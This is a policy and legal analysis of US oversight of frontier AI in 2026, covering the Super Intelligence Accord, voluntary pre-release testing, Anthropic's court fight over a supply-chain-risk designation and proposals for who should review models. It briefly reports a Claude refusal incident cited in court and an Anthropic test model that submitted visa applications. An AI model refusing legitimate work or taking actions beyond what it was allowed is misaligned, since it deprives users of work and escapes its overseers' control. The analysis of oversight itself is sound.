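On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

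The signatories promised four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
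4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually become part of laws or regulations. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. So each company can choose who checks its work, and two auditors could apply quite different standards.

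The Accord had no published deadlines until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. According to the White House statement reported by CNA, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

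These steps come in a slightly awkward order. An auditor hired in December could spend a month without minimum standards to audit against, and the board committee could meet on the day the company finishes writing those standards. The first reviews will probably show whether each company has set up the required bodies, but not whether its controls work.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it might still face legal trouble if it had lied to customers or investors. For example, if it advertised an independent audit that never took place, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. The company could have avoided that risk by openly leaving the Accord.

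The table compares the Accord with the two other voluntary instruments.

| | Testing agreements with CAISSI | August framework | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parties | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Developers that choose to take part; no public list | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
| Public text | Summaries only | None, apart from the order | Yes |
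| What the company does | Gives testers access before and after release | Asks whether a model is covered, gives access for up to 30 days, helps select partners | Sets up controls, an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee |
| Remedy for breach | Possibly a claim for breach of contract | None in the order | None |
| Exit | Terms not public | Not submitting the next model | No known procedure |

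As far as is publicly known, none of the three requires a company to wait for government approval before a launch. The Accord does not even give the government access to a model. Meta, which has no known testing agreement, signed the Accord, perhaps because it required less.

The testing agreements and the framework overlap a good deal. Before the August briefing, Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. A company already submitting its models to government testers would therefore gain little independence by staying out, and might annoy the officials it dealt with every week.

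### The argument that voluntary review is really licensing

The Center for American Progress has claimed that the administration created a de facto licensing system, in which no law requires permission to release a model but releasing without it is predictably punished. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A laboratory may lawfully refuse to submit its model or to delay it.
2. If it refuses, the government can make it pay in other ways.
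3. The government has shown that it will do so.
4. If a laboratory cannot safely release a model without permission, the permission works as a licence.

The first step, that a lab can say no and launch anyway, is nearly always true. The exceptions are that the lab may have promised access in a testing agreement, or an existing export restriction may cover its model. The other three steps need more evidence.

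### What a refusal could cost

The government can hurt a lab most easily through its purchasing. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An agency can generally decline to renew such an agreement, and it can set terms for the next one. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

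Officials could use the same method to make pre-release testing a condition of federal contracts. That would probably be the easiest way to turn a voluntary review into a binding one, because a company that signs a contract has to keep it. But it would bind only companies that want federal customers, and Meta needs those customers less than most of its rivals do.

The direct contracts are a small part of what a lab could lose. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures against it, if they stood in full, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be about 20 times the yearly value of the $200 million agreement. Anthropic had an interest in giving a large estimate, but the order gives some support for it. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had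 switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Export controls can do even more damage. The Commerce Department's directive in June led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. The Defense Production Act is a less convincing threat. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he might use the Act to make the company supply its model, Claude, without restrictions, but he never did.

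The Defense Production Act is a better basis for demanding information from a lab, which is how President Biden used it in 2023, than for stopping a release. The President may not use the Act's main powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. A finished model is hardly scarce, although the chips it runs on may be.

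### The supply-chain-risk designation

The best evidence that the government will punish a refusal is the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic in a dispute over military use of Claude. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

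At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude even for work unrelated to those contracts.

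The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Hegseth based it on two statutes. On 9 March Anthropic filed two challenges to the designation, which had different results. It filed them separately because the law requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
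| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, two to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation remains in force |

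In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She had unusually good evidence of motive, because Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The department had also kept negotiating. On the morning after the formal designation, one of Hegseth's under secretaries wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here", which makes it hard to believe that the under secretary considered him a saboteur.

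The California court also found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or switch off a Claude model once the military had deployed it. Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that Hegseth had exceeded his authority by telling contractors to boycott the company. She said the department was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court read the other statute much more broadly. It interpreted "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as looking at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive and deliberately subversive acts. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported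 Anthropic in the case, warns that the ruling treats ordinary licensing terms as a security threat.

The majority was also deferential about the facts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency. Lin had considered the same incident and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

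The D.C. Circuit majority excused the Department of War for skipping steps that the statute requires before an exclusion, calling the omission harmless error, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. It lets the Defense Department exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts, but contractors have to remove the products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Even so, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once" to create risks for Anthropic and its customers.

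Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). As of 4 December, the court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

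### Would the government punish a laboratory for refusing a review?

The designation shows that the administration will heavily penalize an American company that refuses one of its demands. But the demand in that case concerned how the military could use a product it was buying. No laboratory is publicly known to have refused a review under the August framework, so nobody outside the government knows how officials would respond to a refusal.

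A designation for refusing a review would also be harder to justify, because the Defense Department and its cloud providers already test each Claude model before approving it for operational use. They could still do this if the company had declined a 30-day review before release. The department might reply that it can't trust a company that hides its models from the NSA, and that argument might well succeed, given how far the appeals court deferred to Hegseth.

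A designation under the Supply Chain Security Act would not stop the release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and released Fable 5 while the designation was in force. The Commerce Department's export directive is the only measure known to have taken a frontier model off the market.

That directive is better evidence for the licensing argument, especially since Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, came close to an explicit threat in July when he reminded companies of the bureau's tools. But the government had a specific complaint about Fable 5's safeguards, and according to a source close to Anthropic, the government had approved the model's release beforehand. If so, the directive is poor evidence that the government punishes companies for releasing without permission.

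Both measures also applied to the same company, which had a bad relationship with the administration. Officials might treat Google or OpenAI more leniently. Still, punishing one company publicly can be enough to make the others cautious. OpenAI's reluctant agreement to limit GPT-5.6 may be an example.

The public evidence therefore does not support the claim that refusal is *predictably* punished. Refusal is still clearly risky, and riskier for a company that sells to the government or depends on foreign customers.

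### Does permission that is risky to refuse work as a licence?

A voluntary review has some of the effects of a licence if a lab is afraid to release a model without permission. The lab shows officials its model, waits for an answer and changes its plans if they object. But it does not get the protections that usually come with a licence. A factory that applies for a pollution permit can generally read the criteria, get a written decision and appeal a refusal. Once it has the permit, it can usually operate as long as it meets the conditions.

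An official who gives a laboratory an informal "yes" may not have the authority to speak for other agencies, and the laboratory has no permit to show a judge if one of them objects later. In this respect, the present arrangement could be worse for a laboratory than a well-designed licensing law.

The voluntary framework is also weaker than a licence because a lab can legally release a frontier model without a review, whereas operating without a required licence is usually illegal. A company with little federal business could reasonably decide to risk skipping the review. The reported exemption for open-weight models also puts much of the industry outside the framework.

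The administration says that it approves nothing and that companies decide when and to whom they release their models. This is legally correct, but it would be more persuasive if the White House stated in writing that a company would suffer no disadvantage for declining a review. The government would give up little by making that promise if the framework is as voluntary as officials claim, but it does not appear to have published one.

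Labs also have their own reasons to cooperate. A company gets test results and a review it can point to if something goes wrong later. Just Security suggests that the leading companies also gain from deciding with the White House who gets the best models, because this makes it harder for smaller competitors to catch up. The order sets no limit on how long "early access" may last, so a company and the government could restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

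OpenAI's conduct gives some support to the view that companies participate willingly. It published a nine-page paper on governing frontier AI on the day Trump signed the order, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. A company that asks for mandatory testing is not submitting to voluntary testing only out of fear. But OpenAI may want testing without wanting officials to choose its customers, so its support for evaluations does not explain everything it agreed to in June.

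Courts would probably stop the government from imposing an openly mandatory licensing scheme without a statute. But that also gives officials a reason to keep their demands informal. A judge can strike down a written rule, but has much less to review when a company "voluntarily" delays a release after a telephone call.

The licensing argument is strongest for the leading closed models in June and July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had just seen what an export restriction could do. It is weaker for the industry as a whole. Outsiders know too little about how officials have used the framework since August to be confident either way.

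### What a laboratory could argue in court

If the National Cyber Director ordered a laboratory to delay a model, the laboratory's simplest argument would be that neither the statute that created his office nor the executive order gives him that authority. The laboratory could also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, though not over most export-control decisions.

That Act normally applies only to a final action with legal consequences. Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic qualified, according to the California court, but a request to wait two weeks probably would not. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority by telling agencies to stop using its products, so a President can evidently affect a company considerably by instructing only his own officials.

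A laboratory could strengthen its case with the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political significance. The power to decide which AI models reach the public would very likely qualify. Congress wrote the Export Control Reform Act to control what goes to foreigners, so a court might doubt that Congress also meant it to give Commerce control over a product's general release.

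The government would reply that courts should be more careful in matters of national security, but the law on this is unsettled. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a statute on emergency economic powers did not authorise the President's tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. In any case, the doctrine helps only against an official who claims a power under a statute, so it doesn't help against one who merely asks for a delay.

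One First Amendment argument against a licensing requirement is that releasing a model is a form of speech, so the requirement would be a prior restraint, a government restriction that stops speech before it happens. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas.

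A developer that publishes its model's weights could make a similar argument, though people cannot read weights the way they read source code. The argument is weaker for a closed model, because its developer sells access to the model and publishes nothing about how it works. No court appears to have ruled on the argument for either kind of frontier model.

A laboratory that says officials punished it for criticising them has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. It does not need to prove that its model is speech. Anthropic won on a claim of this kind in California. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute joined, supported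 the company.

But the appeals court concluded from the same events that the exclusion had nothing to do with Anthropic's public advocacy. Future officials can also avoid Hegseth's mistake by writing a dry letter about technical risks and posting no insults online, which will make it much harder for the company to prove why they acted.

The last argument is about informal pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books sent distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court found the notices to be unconstitutional censorship because distributors understandably treated them as threats.

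The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), holding that officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it with government action in order to suppress speech. The NRA claimed that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its support for gun rights, and the Court allowed the case to continue. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat and whether the official mentioned consequences.

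By these standards, a call from the Commerce Secretary looks more coercive than one from the head of OSTP, because the Secretary can follow it with an export restriction. Kessler's remark about BIS's tools would also help a laboratory's case. But these cases protect speech, not business decisions in general, so a laboratory would have to persuade the court that the release was expressive or that the officials had really wanted to silence its opinions.

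Customers who sued over a delayed model would also have difficulty establishing standing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing to sue, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts. The government could similarly argue that the laboratory had its own reasons to delay the model.

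### Why laboratories rarely sue

Anthropic went to court over the designation but not over the export directive, although the directive did more immediate harm to its products. One likely reason is that the company could negotiate an end to the directive within weeks. The designation had no end date, and Anthropic had already refused the concession that might have ended it.

Litigation is slow, which favours negotiation. The appeals court took 200 days to reject Anthropic's petition, even on an expedited schedule. At the pace of early 2026, a leading laboratory could release four frontier models in that time. The California court acted faster, temporarily blocking the government's measures after 17 days, but the appeals court refused to do the same in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court described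 the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

A lab can also win one case and lose the next, as Anthropic did. Suing may reveal confidential information about the lab's models, and the lab will need the goodwill of the same officials when it releases another one. Most labs would probably rather accept a two-week delay than sue.

Making a request informally is often enough to prevent a lawsuit. If a lab refuses and faces no consequences, it has suffered no harm to sue over. If it agrees, the government can claim it did so voluntarily. The lab has a good case mainly when it refuses and officials then openly punish it, which is the situation it most wants to avoid.

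## Who should hold the decision: the White House, the security agencies or a civilian reviewer

A laboratory that wants a clear answer about a planned release must ask officials who may lack the authority to give one. There are four main ideas for improving this. A White House coordinator or the security agencies could make the decision. Congress could create a civilian reviewer with its own statute and budget. Or the government could stop reviewing models before release and rely on disclosure, audits and liability.

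Whoever decides needs access to classified information about cyberattacks and the technical skill to understand a frontier model. They should also be quick, reasonably independent of politicians and AI companies, and accountable to Congress and the courts.

### What a legal power to approve consists of

Kevin Hassett based his idea of licensing AI models on the approval of new drugs. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company may not sell a new drug across state lines until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The Act sets a standard and a deadline for the FDA's decision, requires the agency to explain a refusal, and lets the company appeal. The table compares this process with how frontier models are treated now.

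| Element | New drug | Covered frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Adequate tests of safety and "substantial evidence" that the drug works | A secret threshold for coverage; no known standard for release |
| Deadline | 180 days, unless the company agrees to more | Up to 30 days of access, with no decision at the end |
| Record | Written grounds for a refusal; published reviews of approved drugs | Nothing public |
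| Appeal | A hearing at the FDA, then a federal appeals court | None in Executive Order 14409 |

The most serious gap is probably the lack of a standard for approving models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. Officials have since finished the framework, but its reported definitions cover only which models to review, not what would make a model safe enough to release.

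A full approval process like the FDA's for drugs would be too slow for AI. The FDA usually aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, and at the pace of early 2026 a leading laboratory could release six frontier models in that time.

The law on drug trials is a better model. A company that wants to test a new drug on people submits its plans to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The FDA must give its reasons for a hold. If the company asks in writing to have it lifted, the FDA must answer in writing within 30 days.

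A law on frontier models could copy this by letting the developer release its model on day 31 unless an agency had ordered it to wait. A staff shortage or unreturned calls could not then delay the release.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House Chief of Staff, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

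The White House does not appear to have published the Force's charter, but Politico obtained a copy, and three people familiar with the discussions confirmed its authenticity. The fullest account is N1's Croatian article *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which relays Politico's report. Under the charter, the Force is to find ways for the government and companies to prepare for and respond to threats from AI. It must also report on the risks, including risks to civil liberties and the possible effects of excessive regulation.

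The Force's members come from across the government and include officials from the NSA and the health department. David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, advise it from outside. It lasts for 120 days, but Wiles can extend it or transfer its functions to another agency.

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force formally adopted the charter on 15 October. If the 120 days began then, they end on 12 February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the members also set up three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson the one on law enforcement. According to a White House account carried in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

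The reported text of the charter does not give the Force power to approve or stop a release, and Trump's announcement did not specify its powers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders have nevertheless warned AI companies that they will not tolerate late incident reports. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

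The warning has some weight because the members keep the powers of their ordinary jobs. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. The Justice Department has also set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that prosecutors should, when asked, notify the task force if they seek to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges. That may prevent duplicated investigations, but it also gives senior political appointees an early chance to discourage prosecutors from investigating.

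The Force changes the position of the three offices in different ways, though it leaves their legal powers alone:

- ONCD gains a specific job. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross runs a working group with Clayton on carrying out the White House Accord. But Clayton now coordinates AI policy across the government, which overlaps with Cairncross's own role on cyber matters.
- OSTP's position is less clear. The Force has commissioned its risk study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, co-chairs as APST. But Clayton said that Sacks, the other co-chair, would lead the study.
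- Commerce has nobody among the four leaders. Michael's committee is to design the system through which laboratories warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks. Anthropic promised the Commerce Department in June that it would report security risks, so the two channels may overlap.

The best argument for a coordinator is OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6. The company dealt with at least four offices and could not tell whose approval would be enough. A chairman with the President's backing could give companies one answer. As head of the intelligence community, Clayton can also see the NSA's evidence, which Commerce officials may not be able to see.

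Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term, expects oversight to develop through discussion, as it did in finance. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* relays an interview in which he cited risk models that banks and investment firms created with the Federal Reserve and the SEC. But those discussions take place under statutes that let the regulators inspect and punish firms, and the Force has no similar statute of its own. A bank knows what the Federal Reserve can do if its advice is ignored, and a court can review what the Federal Reserve does.

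Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative has no lasting strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Her objection seems right, since Trump or Wiles can redirect the Force at will. If the Force's advice leads Commerce to restrict a model, the developer can challenge only Commerce's action.

The Force is also close to the industry. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and Sacks is a technology investor who pressed Trump to weaken the June order. Industry experience is useful, but a risk study under Sacks is unlikely to recommend a strong regulator.

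### The security agencies

The Director of the NSA already decides which models count as covered, and Congress could also let him decide whether they are safe to release. The NSA is well placed to judge whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, because it knows of unpublished attacks. It also has secure facilities and staff who are already cleared to see the evidence. A civilian agency would need years to build the same expertise.

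The Director of the NSA would be judging models by a benchmark that his own agency helped to write. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no expert outside this small group could catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark gave too little weight to attacks on hospital software, a dangerous model could pass, and the NSA would repeat the error in its check.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments. These are private non-profit organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. They have staff with security clearances, and because their agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from AI developers. Security agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in much the same way, with independent assessors testing a service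 before officials authorise it.

This would be an improvement, though it would add time and cost. The centres would be independent of AI companies but less so of the Defense Department, which sponsors those the Federation suggests. They may hesitate to criticise their main customer's benchmarks.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A small water utility could then see whether it qualified for early access, and the NSA would not have to reveal any of its hacking tasks.

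The NSA also has mixed motives because it both protects government systems and hacks foreign ones. A model that finds unknown flaws is therefore valuable to it as well as dangerous. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems an attractive target.

A biological or chemical threat would be further from the NSA's expertise. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argued that officials will neglect privacy, civil rights and consumer protection if they treat model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. Congress's intelligence committees can question the NSA in private, but a family whose hospital went offline would probably never learn why the agency had cleared the model.

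### A civilian agency with a statute

Congress could instead turn CAISSI into a proper regulator. It would have to create the centre by law, give it far more than its present $10 million a year and let it demand access to models. It would also have to say whether the centre could stop a release.

Arguing for a civilian reviewer, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hopes that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts can make policy that best serves the public. A civilian agency could publish its standards, take comments on them and explain its decisions. It could test for biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, as CAISI already does. Companies also seem more willing to work with a civilian agency than with the intelligence agencies.

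A statute would make a reviewer more independent, but only up to a point. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single director of a powerful consumer finance agency from dismissal by the President. A President could therefore probably dismiss the head of an AI regulator. Congress could still require the agency to publish its findings and give written reasons, so that the public would at least notice if a new director reversed a decision for no good reason.

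The harder problem is that testers don't yet know how to measure everything a regulator would need to judge. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test AI agents, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Evaluators have usually checked only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. An agency with strong legal powers but weak tests could block harmless models and approve dangerous ones. It could begin with cyber and biological tests, where the methods are better, and leave out risks it can't yet measure.

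### Disclosure, audits and liability

The government could also let companies release models without asking permission, and hold them responsible if something goes wrong. Kupor is probably the best advocate of this in the administration. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he says companies have to make sure their products are safe before release and tell the government about problems. He suggests independent auditors could report to a company's board, while officials check the results and enforce existing laws, including product liability law.

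This would avoid delays, and no official would have to predict what a new model will do. It would also be difficult to use for political favours before a launch, because officials would have no permission to grant. Kupor said officials would not just "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done the work.

A regulator can be fairly powerful without approving products in advance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets safety standards. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, but the agency can order a recall if a car doesn't. A similar law for AI could let an agency take a closed model off the market after release, which is roughly what Commerce did to Fable 5 by stretching export controls. A recall would do little about an open-weight model.

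Liability also works badly for very large harms. If a criminal used a model to shut down a power grid, the victims would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the damage, even though someone else carried out the attack. The losses might exceed what the company could pay, and a lawsuit would come too late for patients who died when their ventilators lost power.

Audits can find problems earlier, but AI companies can currently limit what outside evaluators see or stop working with them. An audit law would therefore have to guarantee auditors access and probably give someone other than the company a say in choosing them.

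One compromise is a self-regulatory organisation, a body in which companies write and enforce rules for their own industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, attributes the idea to Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Clayton would recognise the design, because stockbrokers already have such an organisation, which can fine or expel members under the SEC's supervision. It would be riskier in AI, where a handful of companies could write rules that suit themselves and burden smaller competitors. The brokers' version is credible largely because the SEC supervises it, and AI has no equivalent regulator.

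### Dividing the work

The table gives a rough rating of the four arrangements.

| Test | White House coordinator | NSA | Civilian agency | No gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical skill | Borrowed from agencies | High on hacking, lower on biology and chemistry | Potentially high, with enough money | Mostly inside the companies |
| Classified knowledge | High | High | Depends on the NSA's help | Low |
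| Independence from politics | Very low | Fairly low | Moderate | High before release |
| Independence from industry | Doubtful | Fairly high | Depends on its staff and funding | Low if companies choose their auditors |
| Speed | High when Wiles takes an interest | Fairly high | Depends on its deadline and staff | Very high |
| Accountability | Low | Low in public | High | Mostly after harm |

A civilian agency seems the most accountable choice and the NSA seems to have the most cyber expertise, so it would make sense to give both a role. Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March. The NSA tests its hacking ability, the civilian agency tests everything else, and both send their results to the civilian agency's director. The developer may release the model unless she issues a written order to wait by 31 March. The developer can appeal an order, and judges can read the classified part of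 the evidence in private, as they already do in some national security cases.

The statute would have to make clear that the NSA gives evidence and the director decides, or the confusion of June 2026 could return. It would also have to settle whether Commerce could still use export controls against a model that had passed review. If Commerce could do so on the same evidence, clearance would offer very little protection.

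This arrangement is more burdensome than the present one for a company that officials already trust, and how well it works depends on the agency's staff. If Congress won't pay for capable testers, disclosure and audits, backed by the power to recall models, would probably be better than a weak agency that can block releases.

### The bills in Congress

The most prominent bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Trahan wrote with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. She has been reworking it, and Lau and colleagues relay Politico's account of the new version. It would make three main changes:

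- Federal law would override only those state AI laws that are less strict. A state could therefore keep tougher rules.
- Companies would have to report more safety incidents.
- Companies would have to disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build new models while people do little of the work, and submit to audits of it.

These changes would bring the bill closest to the fourth approach, with duties to disclose and submit to audits but no power for an agency to stop a release. The account doesn't name the agency that would be in charge. The choice matters because reports to the FTC could lead to an enforcement case, while reports to CAISI would mainly improve its tests.

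The Congressional Research Service lists two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require an evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. A 2024 Senate bill of the same name covered algorithms that make decisions on matters such as jobs and housing. It would have required developers to do a preliminary evaluation themselves and, if that showed harm was plausible, to hire an independent auditor for a full evaluation before deployment. The FTC would have been the main federal enforcer. If the newer bill follows that design, it would do little about a model that is good at hacking.

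The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a discussion draft that its sponsors circulated for comment before formally introducing it. It would set frameworks for transparency and assessment, and for security testing of frontier models. The Research Service's short description mentions neither a lead agency nor a power to block a model.

The clearest recent proposal to let the government halt the deployment of AI models with catastrophic risks came from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, in a roadmap published in November. The roadmap also calls for mandatory incident reports and liability rules.

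### After the midterm elections

The elections of 3 November 2026 made an AI law more likely, but not necessarily a strong one. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote.

Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, though his support could still be valuable. Her bill could pass the House without any Republican votes. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, it would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed it, both chambers would need two-thirds majorities to override him. With every member voting, that would take at least 31 Republicans in the House, on present figures, and 11 in the Senate.

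H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Trahan will have to introduce it again. Democrats also disagree about who in Congress should handle AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, did not rule out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea.

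There is some bipartisan support. Two Democrats and a Republican lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members. They plan to help write bills and use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what went wrong after a serious incident.

Congress could also attach an AI provision to a larger bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto. Members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill this autumn. Congress created ONCD through an earlier defense bill. Trump vetoed that bill for unrelated reasons in December 2020, and both chambers overrode him within ten days. Congress could give CAISI more money through an ordinary spending bill, which would be useful even if it never lets the centre stop a release.
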